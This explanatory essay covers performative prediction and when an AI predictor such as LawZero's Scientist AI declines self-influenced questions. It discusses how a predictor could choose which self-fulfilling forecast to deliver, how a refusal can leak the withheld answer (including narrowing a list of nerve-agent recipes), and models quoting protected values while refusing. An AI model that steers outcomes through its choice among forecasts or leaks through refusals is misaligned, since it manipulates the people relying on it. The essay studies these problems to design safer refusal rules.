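# When a predictor declines questions it would itself influence: what the refusal reveals and how it could steer policy

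## Why a predictor might decline a question about its own effects

A forecast is performative when publishing it changes the probability of the event it describes. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail can make the failure more likely, because depositors read it and move their money. Economists and sociologists have argued about such forecasts since the 1920s. The subject has returned in AI safety, where some researchers want to build a predictor, a system that gives probabilities for statements about the world and takes no other action. They hope that a system without goals will be safer than an AI agent. People still act on the predictor's answers, so some of the questions it receives are self-influenced, meaning that the true answer depends noticeably on what the predictor says. The predictor could respond to such a question with a refusal, a visible reply that gives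 no probability.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

The reaction function R(q) is the probability of an event once the predictor has published the answer q. For an ordinary question, R(q) is the same for every q. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple formulas for questions where the published answer affects the probability. Both start from p, the probability the event would have without the forecast.

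Under the "drift" formula, R(q) = sq + (1 − s)p, publishing a forecast q moves the event's probability a share s of the way from its initial value p toward q. Inflation is the usual example, since firms that expect higher prices raise their own. Under "reversion", a forecast near 0 or 1 pulls the probability back toward 0.5, as when a near-certain election forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Suppose the favourite's chance is 0.9 and a forecaster publishes that figure. The reversion formula then puts the chance at about 0.64, so publishing the accurate forecast makes it badly wrong. A forecaster who allowed for the effect would publish about 0.78, the value at which the forecast matches the resulting chance.

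An answer q is self-consistent when R(q) = q, meaning that it is still correct after people have read it and acted on it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such an answer a fixed point, a forecast that the forecaster still believes after making it.

The existence of self-consistent answers was once seriously disputed. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the argument to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1928 denied that public prediction of social events was possible. The sociologist Robert K. Merton later popularised the self-fulfilling prophecy, which he defined as an initially false belief that evokes behaviour that makes it true (reproduced in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance*, 2024).

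Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern in 1954. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out their argument for when a prediction can come true even though making it public may alter events. Let R(q) be the probability of the event after a prediction of q is published. On a plot of R(q) against q, the curve lies on or above the diagonal at q = 0, because a probability cannot be negative, and on or below it at q = 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the curve is continuous, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the value of q at that point is a self-consistent answer.

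The proof assumes that the reaction function is continuous, and critics have disputed this. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) credits Henshel with the view that continuous reaction functions misdescribe how societies behave and that the theorem rarely applies. The paper also describes John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations as building on the 1954 proofs.

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the problem into machine learning as performative prediction. They distinguished a performatively stable model, the counterpart of a self-consistent answer, from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss once its own influence is taken into account. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule (a rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no effects), there are reaction functions with only one self-consistent answer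 where a different answer earns a higher expected score. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that accurate prediction of social events is always possible and computationally efficient, however the predictions influence the data, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which accurate answer a predictor ought to give.

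### A licensing law with two correct forecasts

Suppose a government office asks a widely trusted predictor whether the legislature will pass a licensing law for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, by the end of 2028. If nobody asks, the chance is 0.4. If the predictor publishes a probability below 0.5, wavering legislators conclude that the bill will fail and spend their effort elsewhere, and the chance falls to 0.2. If it publishes 0.5 or more, new sponsors sign on, the companies start bargaining over terms instead of fighting the bill, and the chance rises to 0.8. These numbers are invented and deliberately simplified.

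Publishing either 0.2 or 0.8 makes the event's probability equal the published number, so both answers are self-consistent. The no-question baseline, which is the probability if nobody had asked the predictor, is 0.4. Publishing 0.4 would be inaccurate because it makes the probability 0.2, even though the baseline seems like the neutral answer. The predictor's influence over the event is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities the event could have depending on which answer the predictor publishes, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

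The 1954 theorem does not cover this reaction function because the function jumps at 0.5. The example has two self-consistent answers because of the particular numbers used. If they were swapped, a low forecast would alarm the bill's supporters into action and raise its chance of passing to 0.8, while a high forecast would make them complacent and lower it to 0.2, so every answer would be false once published.

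Scoring for accuracy does not help to choose between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected squared error of a correct forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.16 in both cases, and the expected logarithmic scores are also equal. The tie is partly due to the symmetric numbers, but one also occurs in the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, where a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run and the self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Expected squared error is highest at 0.6, where the outcome is least certain, and equal at 0.1 and 0.9, even though a forecast of 0.1 probably saves the bank and a forecast of 0.9 probably makes it fail.

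In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worried that the purely predictive AI they proposed might in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to deliver. Heitzig argues that influence alone is not a defect, since people consult a predictor so that they can act on what they learn. The problem arises when several answers are self-consistent, because a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for choosing among them. On this view, refusal is worth considering when the predictor has such a choice, and much less so when its answer simply influences events.

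### The Scientist AI design

The most developed proposal for a predictor of this kind is Scientist AI, from the nonprofit LawZero. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as honest prediction by a system that pursues no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the proposal and proves a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous system.

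The central component is the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. Training pushes it toward the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and a fixed body of data. The data separate "this source claimed X" from "X is true", and training uses no signal about the consequences of the Predictor's answers. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, and it never refuses to give a probability.

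Refusal happens in the Scaffold, the auditable code around the Predictor that controls what is released. For a self-influenced question, the Scaffold can query the Predictor for the event's probability if the system published a value q. The query treats publication as an intervention, written do(·), so the published value is set by hand and not used as evidence of what the system knew. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes training on questions like these and acknowledges that ensuring accurate answers to them remains an open problem.

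The Scaffold then looks for a self-consistent answer, a value of q that matches the estimate it produces. If there are several, the Scaffold picks one by explicit, audited criteria. Bengio and colleagues give the example of preferring the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm. If no value matches, the Scaffold can release one that comes close.

Before release, the answer has to pass the Guardrail, the part of the Scaffold that withholds an answer when releasing it is predicted to raise the risk of a named harm. The designers fix a harmful event H in advance. With c for the context of the deployment and Q for the Predictor's estimate, the Guardrail computes

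Δ = [ logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(noprediction)) ]₊

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of a probability p, and the subscript plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. If Δ is greater than or equal to a threshold α, the system outputs "noprediction" in place of the number. Withholding is thus the yardstick for every release, on the assumption that silence is the cautious option.

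Log-odds measure changes in small risks roughly by the ratio of the new risk to the old. A rise in the risk of H from 1.1% to 1.3% gives a Δ of about 0.17, the same as a rise from 50% to about 54%. The threshold α must be above zero to be useful, because at α = 0 the rule would withhold even an answer with no effect on H.

To apply the formula to the licensing law, let H be a serious accident with a frontier AI system by 2030. Assume that H has a probability of 0.5% if the law passes and 1.5% if it does not, and that a refusal leaves the law's chance of passing at its baseline of 40%.

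| Reply | Chance of the law | Risk of H | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "noprediction" | 0.4 | 1.1% | (comparison point) |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3% | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7% | 0 |

With α at 0.1, the Guardrail blocks 0.2 and allows 0.8; with α at 0.2, it allows both. But a Scaffold that breaks ties by predicted harm would always select 0.8, which the Guardrail would allow, so the system would double the law's chance of passing without a refusal. If the designers had instead specified a harm that the law makes more likely, the same code would select 0.2. Either way, the protection the design offers is that the criterion is written down where an auditor can find it.

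Bengio and colleagues define q in two ways, and an implementer would have to resolve the ambiguity. In the definition of Δ, q is the Scaffold's self-consistent answer, but in the definition of the guarded output, it is the Predictor's plain estimate, with no intervention on the published value. The two agree for ordinary questions but may differ for self-influenced ones.

### Three possible triggers for refusal

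Discussions of refusal tend to conflate three conditions, each of which can hold without the others. Under an influence trigger, the predictor refuses when its influence over the event exceeds some limit. Under a multiplicity trigger, it refuses when the question has more than one self-consistent answer. Under a harm trigger, it refuses when releasing the answer would raise the risk of a named harm, whether or not the answer affects the event in question. Four cases show how much these triggers differ.

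| Question | Influence | Self-consistent answers | Harm from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing law | 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 | Depends on the harm named |
| Drift with s = 0.6 and p = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 only | None at 0.4 |
| Small jump: 0.48 after a forecast below 0.5, otherwise 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.48 and 0.52 | Probably slight |
| Whether a given recipe yields a nerve agent | 0 | The true answer | High |

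The drift case has the same baseline and the same influence as the licensing law. The predictor's answer could move the event's probability anywhere from 0.16 to 0.76, but the only self-consistent answer is 0.4. That is the baseline, so publishing it doesn't change the probability. An influence trigger would make the predictor refuse this question even though it has a correct and harmless answer.

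Whether that refusal is a mistake depends on how far one trusts the predictor to be accurate. Influence measures what a predictor could do if it were free to publish any number, including false ones. The gap between the self-consistent answers measures what it could do while staying accurate, and is never larger than the influence. Someone with good independent checks on accuracy can consider only the gap, which is 0 in the drift case and 0.6 for the licensing law. Those checks are hard to come by for one-off political events, because a single outcome will seldom show that a forecast of 0.9 was false. Someone without them has a reason to care about influence even when there is only one self-consistent answer.

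The published design declines questions based on predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining when the Predictor's approximation error is large, but the formal rule for "noprediction" depends only on Δ, so high influence does not trigger it unless the named harm also changes. When several answers are self-consistent, the Scaffold chooses one instead of declining to answer. In the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, a second instance of the system likewise filters out queries that are likely to cause significant harm.

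In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest a guardrail that holds back a forecast whose effects on the world would breach ethical guidelines, for example by swaying an election. This is the nearest thing to a rule triggered by influence, but it still depends on an ethical judgement. LawZero has not adopted the further option of refusing on influence alone.

Such a rule would resemble another idea in the same 2025 paper, which is to ask only counterfactual questions. The asker requests the probability of the event assuming that the answer has no effect on the world, for instance because someone deletes it before anyone reads it. This rules out self-fulfilling answers, since an unread answer cannot influence the event. For the licensing law, the counterfactual answer is 0.4.

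Heitzig objects that the counterfactual approach's assumption that nobody sees the answer becomes false as soon as the asker reads it, so the answer describes the wrong world. This is a serious problem for published forecasts. The law's chance would be 0.4 if nobody saw the number, but legislators who mistake 0.4 for a forecast will lower that chance to 0.2. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of values instead of a single number. A predictor that refuses because of its influence also sets the self-referential question aside, as the counterfactual approach does, but it publishes no figure that readers could mistake for a forecast. The law's chance stays at 0.4 only if nobody draws a conclusion from the refusal.

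## What a refusal tells the asker, and what it does to the outcome

Anyone who knows roughly when a predictor refuses can learn something from each refusal. How much they learn depends on how often the predictor refuses questions that meet its stated condition for refusing, and how often it refuses for other reasons.

### Inferring influence from a refusal

Suppose a predictor with an influence trigger receives 1,000 questions, and its influence exceeds the limit on 100 of them. It refuses 95 of those and misses the other 5 because its estimates of influence are imperfect. It also refuses 45 of the remaining 900 for ordinary reasons, such as ambiguous wording. High-influence questions therefore make up 95 of the 140 refusals, so a refusal raises the chance of high influence from 10% to about 68%.

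Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. Let π be the asker's prior probability that the question has high influence, t the share of high-influence questions that the predictor refuses, and e the share of other questions that it refuses. Then

P(high influence | refusal) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)e)

A refusal multiplies the asker's prior odds that the question is high-influence by t/e, which here is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The predictor answers 5 of the 100 high-influence questions and 855 of the others, so an answer lowers the chance of high influence to about 0.6%.

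The table gives the chance of high influence after a refusal for different priors and rates of ordinary refusal, with t fixed at 95%.

| Ordinary refusals (e) | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| 20% | 5% | 35% | 83% |
| 50% | 2% | 17% | 66% |

The 10% is an average over all questions, and few askers would start from it. Someone who asks about a close vote in a legislature may already think there is a 50% chance that a trusted forecast would influence the result, and a refusal raises that estimate to 95%. Refusing more of the questions it could safely answer would weaken the inference, but it would also make the predictor much less useful. If it refused half of them, a refusal would still raise a 10% prior to 17%.

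The asker needs a rough idea of both refusal rates. A published refusal rule provides part of this, and a record of past refusals provides more. Designers of statistical databases face the same problem with denied queries.

A refusal under an influence trigger also rules out some probabilities for the event. If the influence is at least 0.6, the event's chance would be at least 0.6 after one reply and at most 0.4 after another, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The asker learns that the outcome isn't settled, but not whether the event is more likely to happen than not.

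Knowing that a forecast could move an outcome is of little use to most people, but it can be valuable to a group with a large stake and some means of changing expectations. Suppose a trade association values the licensing law at $4 million and could spend $500,000 on a campaign to make the bill look like a winner. The campaign adds 0.3 to the law's chance of passing if that chance depends on such impressions, and nothing otherwise. At a 10% chance that the outcome is movable, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.3 × $4 million = $120,000, so the campaign isn't worth its cost. A refusal raises the chance that the outcome is movable to about 68% and the expected gain to about $814,000, which is more than the campaign costs.

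This assumes that if the predictor's forecasts can influence a law, a lobbyist's campaign can too. That is plausible but not certain, because legislators may trust the predictor and ignore the lobbyist.

*Kites and Quails* (2023) models a comparable situation in finance, where large investors can sway a central bank's decision. They take market positions that would force a costly readjustment if the bank chose a high interest rate. A bank that cares about those investors adjusts its policy to suit them, and does so more in more concentrated markets. In the model, everyone else loses more when the bank cannot guide markets credibly. If lobbying works similarly, a refusal on the licensing law would help a few large companies more than many small ones.

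### When the refusal depends on the answer

A refusal under an influence trigger need not reveal anything about the answer the predictor would have given, because influence depends on the whole reaction function, or how the outcome would respond to each possible answer. A refusal under a harm trigger, however, is evidence about the answer, because The Guardrail's Δ is calculated for a particular answer q, so whether the system refuses depends on q.

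The licensing law is the simplest example. When α is 0.1 and the named harm is a serious AI accident, the Guardrail blocks the answer 0.2 and allows 0.8. Anyone who knows the rule and can work out that these are the only self-consistent answers can infer from a refusal that the blocked answer was 0.2.

AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will match human experts at most kinds of work, are a less artificial case. Suppose the designers name a reckless race between AI companies as the harm. The system predicts that publishing a short timeline would encourage such a race and that publishing a long one would not, so it withholds every short answer. It also refuses 5% of long answers for ordinary reasons. If the asker's prior chance of a short answer is 0.3, then

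P(short | refusal) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.3 / 0.335 ≈ 0.90

When the predictor does publish an answer, the timeline is always long. The asker's uncertainty about whether the timeline is short or long starts at 0.88 bits and falls to 0.16 bits on average (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). The rule hides the exact date but reveals about four fifths of the information on whether the date is near. If the influence trigger led to refusals equally often for short and long timelines, the asker's probability of a short timeline would stay at 0.3. The arithmetic is the same if the predictor deliberately withholds short timelines because of a hidden preference.

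Even where the case for refusal is clearest, a refusal can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asks whether each of 100 chemical recipes yields a nerve agent, and one does. If the system refuses whenever the answer is "yes" and, for ordinary reasons, 5% of the time when it is "no", it will refuse the working recipe and about five others. The asker has narrowed the list from 100 to about six without receiving a dangerous answer. A system that refused all 100 would have revealed nothing about which one works, but it would have to refuse based on the topic, regardless of the answer.

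Company finance offers evidence that people do draw such conclusions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic* (2021) summarises a 1980s theory of disclosure, which predicts that firms stop publishing earnings forecasts when the news is bad. Later studies found that firms that stopped forecasting did have poorer prospects.

In *Is Silence Golden?*, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal examined 96 firms that publicly stopped giving quarterly earnings guidance between October 2000 and January 2006. Over the three days around the announcement, the firms' shares returned −4.8% on average. Chen and colleagues tie the drop to poor performance, so at least part of it probably reflects bad news that investors inferred from the decision, rather than harm from the silence itself.

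Investors do not always fully infer bad news from a firm's silence. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* confirms that firms without earnings guidance report worse earnings than firms with it, and argues that the silent firms' share prices are too high until the earnings come out. If so, investors who read the silence correctly can sell early to those who do not. A predictor's refusal could give the same advantage to people who have studied its refusal rule.

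### Refusals that quote what they withhold

The calculations so far assume a bare refusal. A language model usually adds an explanation, and the explanation can contain the withheld material.

As part of a study of AI agents in data-sharing systems, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, measured how often models leak a protected value, including while refusing a request. They put the value into the model's context and ran 20 adversarial tasks five times on each of nine configurations of models and tools. Of the 895 trials they counted, 52 leaked the value in the final answer. The model complied with the request in 25 of those, and in the other 27 it declined but quoted the value while declining. Three of the nine configurations never leaked and a few accounted for most of the leaks, so the overall rate of about 6% depends heavily on the mix of models.

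Another of their tests is relevant to preventing this. When the only protection for certain fields was an instruction in the prompt, those fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When software removed the fields first, they reached it in none. But the filter recognised only named fields, and it let through sensitive values that appeared elsewhere in the data in 7 of 7 cases.

The wording of a refusal can reveal a forecast without stating it. "I can't give a figure, because a pessimistic forecast might make the sponsors give up" contains no number, but it shows that the forecast is low and that the sponsors would respond to it. Scientist AI's Scaffold avoids this by returning "noprediction", a fixed symbol with no wording around it. Bengio and colleagues say the system can return explanations alongside a numerical answer. An operator could still lose the protection by putting a conversational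 model in front of the Scaffold and giving it the withheld number.

### Refusal as a reply with its own effect

People respond to a refusal even when its wording reveals nothing. Heitzig models this by treating a reply as a set of probabilities and a refusal as the empty set ∅. The reaction f(∅) is the chance of the event once the predictor has declined to answer.

The value of f(∅) matters even when the predictor answers. Heitzig requires a reported set to stay correct whichever subset of it a reader adopts. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, every self-consistent set must contain f(∅).

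In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. If the predictor announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that becomes her actual chance, so those answers are self-consistent. If it refuses to answer, her chance is 0.4. The procedure starts from 0.4 and calculates what her chance would be if the predictor announced that number, which is about 0.31. Announcing 0.31 would make it about 0.23, and repeating the step leads down to 0.1. Which self-consistent answer the procedure reaches depends on her chance after a refusal. If that were 0.85, the same steps would lead up to 0.9.

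The licensing law has the same structure. Suppose the predictor refuses publicly, and the refusal draws in lobbyists who conclude that the outcome is movable. Opponents of the bill were already campaigning at full strength, while its supporters had nearly given up, so the news helps the supporters more. The law's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.55. (This number is invented, like the others in the example.)

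The rise crosses 0.5, the threshold at which legislators change their behaviour, so announcing 0.4 would lead to 0.2, whereas announcing 0.55 would lead to 0.8. In one version of Heitzig's proposal, the predictor reports the interval from f(∅) to the self-consistent answer that these steps reach. Assuming the reaction to an announced range always falls within the reactions to the values in it, the interval would be 0.2 to 0.4 if refusal had no effect and 0.55 to 0.8 if it attracted the lobbyists.

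Heitzig suggests reading f(∅) as a "no-information baseline". That is accurate only when the refusal carries no information, and the Bayes calculations show that it often carries a good deal. "Never asked" and "asked and refused" are then different baselines, with a chance of 0.4 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. Several things can drive them apart:

- The question itself may attract attention, because people wonder why the government office wanted to know.
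- Readers may infer high influence, or a particular answer, from the refusal.
- The office may turn to a substitute, such as an old opinion poll. Bengio and colleagues expect "noprediction" to be able to trigger a fallback policy, which would have effects of its own.

A private refusal would probably stay closer to the no-question baseline, although the office can still act on what it infers.

Because of this difference, refusing can change the outcome more than answering would. For example, a predictor with an influence trigger refuses to answer in the drift case, even though the correct answer would not have moved the outcome. If lobbyists respond as they do in the licensing example, the refusal moves the outcome by 0.15.

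A refusal can also be self-fulfilling. In the first calculation, 45 of the 140 refusals concerned questions where a forecast would have had little influence. Lobbyists cannot tell these from the others, so they may start a campaign over an outcome that no forecast could have shifted the day before. Once both sides are recruiting undecided legislators, forecasts may begin to matter, as the lobbyists had wrongly believed they already did. Alternatively, both sides may commit so firmly that no later forecast has any effect.

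Bank runs are the more dangerous example. Suppose 10% of banks are weak, and a predictor withholds its forecast for every weak bank to avoid starting a run. It also refuses 5% of questions about sound banks for unrelated reasons. Given a refusal, the chance that the bank is weak rises from 10% to 69%. If depositors withdraw their money whenever that chance exceeds 50%, every refusal starts a run, including those about sound banks.

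### Central banks that declined to give guidance

Central banks have experience of this, because market interest rates depend partly on what investors expect the bank to do. For years the US Federal Reserve used forward guidance, meaning public hints about its next moves. Kevin Warsh dropped it at his first meeting as chair, on 17 June 2026. The Miami Herald reported that Warsh refused to say whether the Fed's commitment to lower inflation would lead to a rate increase, and answered that the rate-setting committee would meet again in six weeks.

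According to Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, the yield on two-year government bonds, which closely follows expectations about the Federal Reserve, rose from 4.05% before the meeting to 4.16% the next day. The ten-year yield rose from 4.43% to 4.49% on the day and then fell back, and the S&P 500 share index lost 1.2%. Rugaber quotes one strategist who thought the lack of guidance might eventually raise mortgage rates by about a quarter of a percentage point.

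The bank also released its officials' projections that day, and investingLive (2026) reported that the median projection for the end of 2026 had risen from 3.4% to 3.8%. Reuters' *Investors brace for less predictable Fed as Warsh rewrites playbook* (2026) attributes the surprise to both the projections and Warsh's comments. These figures cannot be used to separate the effect of refusing guidance from the effect of the projections. Six weeks later, Warsh acknowledged that limited guidance might have contributed to rising market rates, but argued that a more nimble central bank was worth the extra volatility (Campbell, *Warsh welcomes yield spikes as 'change for the better'*, 2026).

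EconReporter's *Warsh Makes the Fed's Reaction Function Unpredictable Again* (2026) describes one way silence can move a market. When investors hold a strong view about future policy and the central bank does not comment, they assume the bank agrees. In the licensing example, if most legislators already believed the bill was doomed, they might likewise take the predictor's refusal as confirmation, and the law's chance could fall below 0.4 instead of rising to 0.55. A designer may therefore know that a refusal will affect the outcome without knowing in which direction.

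Australia provides a sharper contrast between acting and declining to act, although its central bank withheld a bond purchase rather than a forecast. In 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia was trying to hold the yield on the April 2024 government bond at 0.1% to support its message that its main interest rate would not rise until 2024. In the third week of October the yield rose above 0.17%, and the bank announced that it would buy A$1 billion of the bonds. Bloomberg News' *RBA Forced to Defend Bond Target for First Time in Eight Months* (2021) reported that the yield fell to 0.15%. A week later the yield was again well above target, and the bank declined to buy. Cole (2021) reported that investors pushed the yield up to 0.46% and increased their bets on an early rate rise.

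The yield later reached 0.77%. Banking Day lists high inflation figures, rising yields around the world and the lack of buying by the bank among the causes, so this case also doesn't isolate the effect of the bank's decision. But the jump on the day followed directly from the bank's decision not to buy, which investors treated as news about future interest rates. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the Yield Target* calls the exit from the policy disorderly.

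More systematic evidence mostly supports this. In *Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?*, Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues compared countries and found that forward guidance generally reduces the response of government bond yields to economic news, but that guidance tied to a date in the near future increased it. They explain the exception with a model in which a precise public statement makes market prices less informative, which can leave people more uncertain. On this evidence, a central bank that stops giving guidance should usually expect larger swings in yields, although a poorly chosen form of guidance can cause larger swings than giving none.

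### Whether withholding is the cautious choice

The Scientist AI design accounts for the effects of refusal in one respect, because its Guardrail compares the predicted risk after each candidate answer with the predicted risk after a refusal. The comparison varies only the reply to the current question and keeps the refusal rule for all other questions fixed, so it includes the effects of whatever readers have learned to infer from refusals.

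The design does not check the refusal itself. In Remark 5.10, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative option and that nothing happens by default when the system abstains. They write that the appropriate threshold needs a separate analysis where abstention carries risk.

To see what the assumption does, we can change the named harm in the licensing example to one that the law makes more likely, such as a single company gaining control of the frontier AI industry, perhaps because smaller firms can't afford a licence. Suppose the probability of this harm is 1.5% if the law passes and 0.5% if it fails, and that a public refusal raises the law's chance of passing to 0.55, as before. The last two columns give the rise in the log-odds of the harm, with decreases counted as zero.

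| Situation | Chance of the law | Risk of the harm | Rise from "never asked" | Rise from "asked and refused" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asked | 0.40 | 0.90% | 0 | 0 |
| Asked and refused | 0.55 | 1.05% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.2 published | 0.20 | 0.70% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 published | 0.80 | 1.30% | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The refusal raises the log-odds of the harm by 0.16. With α at 0.1, the Guardrail would block an answer that raised them this much relative to a harmless refusal, but it always scores a refusal as zero. The refusal also makes the answer 0.8 look safer, because the Guardrail measures an answer's effect against "asked and refused". With α at 0.3, it allows 0.8, which it would block if it measured against "never asked".

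The error can also go the other way. The original harm is a serious AI accident, which the law makes less likely. A refusal that raises the law's chance to 0.55 therefore lowers the risk of an accident from 1.1% to 0.95%. Compared with refusing, the answer 0.2 now raises the log-odds of an accident by 0.32 instead of 0.17, so a Guardrail with α at 0.2 blocks an answer that it used to allow. The stricter decision is reasonable here, because refusing is safer than it would have been without the lobbyists.

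There is a good argument for using refusal as the baseline, as Bengio and colleagues do. Once someone has asked, the system can only release a number or refuse, so comparing those two is the right way to choose between them. When an operator is deciding whether to offer the service at all, or whether to accept a given class of questions, the right baseline is a world where nobody asked. An operator who looks only at the Guardrail's figures would miss harm that the service causes by refusing.

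The comparison also depends on a good estimate of what happens after a refusal, and there is little evidence for that. Each question receives only one reply, so nobody observes what the other replies would have led to. Heitzig lists this as an open problem for estimating reactions in general. The operator could learn something about refusals from similar questions, but changing the refusal rule may alter what readers infer from a refusal and make the old evidence misleading.

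Remark 5.10 is most plausible for questions like the nerve agent recipe, where a refusal leaves the asker with no answer and little else to act on. Even there, it assumes that the refusal does not confirm the recipe. It is least plausible where people rely on a regular forecast to make decisions. If a predictor that supplies flood warnings to towns below a dam declines to give a figure one evening, some towns may take the silence as an all-clear. Bengio and colleagues say that a system whose decisions are actions needs a conservative default, and here that default might be an evacuation order rather than no answer.

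## Writing a refusal rule whose refusals reveal less

A statistical database holds private records, such as salaries, and answers questions about groups but not individuals. A program called an auditor checks each query and denies any whose answer would expose one person's value. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013; first presented in 2005) showed that the denials can expose those values too. It also gave a condition under which a denial reveals nothing. A designer can adapt that condition to a predictor, but the predictor will then answer fewer questions.

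### How a denied query exposed three numbers

Suppose a database holds three numbers. Someone asks for their sum, and the auditor answers 15. They then ask for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses to answer.

*Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) sets out what the asker can infer from the denial. The maximum cannot be below 5, because the sum would then be less than 15. If it were above 5, say 7, the answer would not show which number was the 7 or what the other two were, so the auditor would have had no reason to deny the query. The maximum must therefore be 5, so the denial reveals that all three numbers are 5, just as the answer would have.

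A refusal can also reveal too much when combined with a later answer. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example with three numbers between 0 and 100, where the auditor must stop anyone from learning a number to within 1. The auditor denies a query for the sum of the first two. This shows that both are near 0 or both are near 100, since any other sum would have left enough uncertainty. The auditor then answers that the second and third numbers add up to 50. The second can't be near 100, so the first two are near 0 and the third is near 50. An auditor that ignores its earlier denials would allow that last answer.

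These are toy cases, but the weakness also affected auditors that researchers had proposed. In a doctoral thesis, Kenthapadi (2006) reports that earlier work had overlooked denials, and that an attacker could use some of these auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

### Decisions the asker could have predicted

In both examples the auditor uses the secret values to decide whether to answer. An auditor is simulatable if a second program could reach the same decisions from the past queries and answers and the new query, without access to the database.

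When asked for the maximum, a simulatable auditor considers every set of three numbers that sums to 15. For one of these sets (5, 5, 5), the answer would reveal all three values, so the auditor denies the query whatever the actual numbers are. An asker who knows the rule could have predicted the denial before asking.

Bayes' rule shows why such a denial is uninformative. Let x be one possible state of the secret data, and let I be everything the asker knows, including the new query. Then

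P(x | I, denial) = P(x | I) × P(denial | x, I) / P(denial | I)

A simulatable auditor's decision depends only on I, so P(denial | x, I) is the same for every x and equals P(denial | I). The fraction is therefore 1, and a denial leaves the asker's beliefs unchanged. In the earlier notation for a predictor's refusals, t equals e, so a refusal multiplies the asker's odds by 1.

The same repair works when the danger is a matter of degree. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* considers a system whose answers must not lead an attacker to assign more than 0.15 probability to the true secret. If the system checked this limit only for the true secret, a rejection could give the secret away, so it checks the limit for every possible secret and rejects the query if the answer would break the limit for any of them.

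The drawback is that the simulatable auditor withholds some answers that would expose nobody, such as "7" when the three numbers are 3, 5 and 7.

Simulatability is also stricter than privacy requires. Suppose the auditor denied the query only when the maximum was 6 or less. A denial would reveal that the maximum lies between 5 and 6, which does not determine any of the three numbers, and the auditor could safely answer "7" when that was the maximum. Its denials would depend on the secret values and so leak a little, but a designer who can tolerate a small leak can answer more queries this way.

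### Using public features of the question

A predictor with an influence trigger resembles the original auditor because it bases its refusals on a private estimate of how the outcome would respond to each answer. Applied literally, the database remedy would have the predictor refuse whenever the asker considers possible some reaction function under which its answer would have too much influence. But the asker can imagine such a function for most questions about what people will decide, so the predictor would refuse nearly all of them.

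A more practical simulatable rule uses public features of the question, such as its topic, the size of the audience or the asker's office. For example, the predictor could refuse any question about whether a legislature will pass a bill if the asker works for the government or intends to publish the answer. The government office that asks about the licensing law would know in advance that it would be refused, so if it thought there was a 50% chance that a forecast could move the vote, it would still think so after the refusal.

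A rule like this is easy to spoil. If a language model sorts questions into topics, its decisions on borderline cases may depend on something the asker cannot reproduce. The operator can reduce this problem by publishing the classifier. Either way, the operator must keep the influence estimate out of the classifier's inputs.

The list of refused topics can also reveal information. Designers will probably choose topics where they expect high influence, so a topic's presence on the list is evidence that its questions are high-influence on average. If the topic is broad and was fixed in advance, this is only weak evidence about any one question. But if an operator adds "frontier AI licensing" to the list the day after the office asks about it, that amounts to refusing that single question.

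A refusal can also inform people other than the asker. If the predictor refuses government offices and answers journalists, a government office learns nothing from being refused, but a lobbyist who hears of the refusal learns that somebody in government was asking.

### Checking both possible answers

Another problem with a harm trigger is that whether the predictor refuses depends on the answer. Research on controlled query evaluation offers a remedy. There, a program called a censor checks each answer against a list of secrets, taking into account what the asker already knows.

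*Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) gives the basic refusal rule for yes-or-no questions. If the asker can already deduce the correct answer, the censor releases it. Otherwise the censor works out what the asker could deduce from a "yes" and from a "no", and refuses if either answer would reveal a secret.
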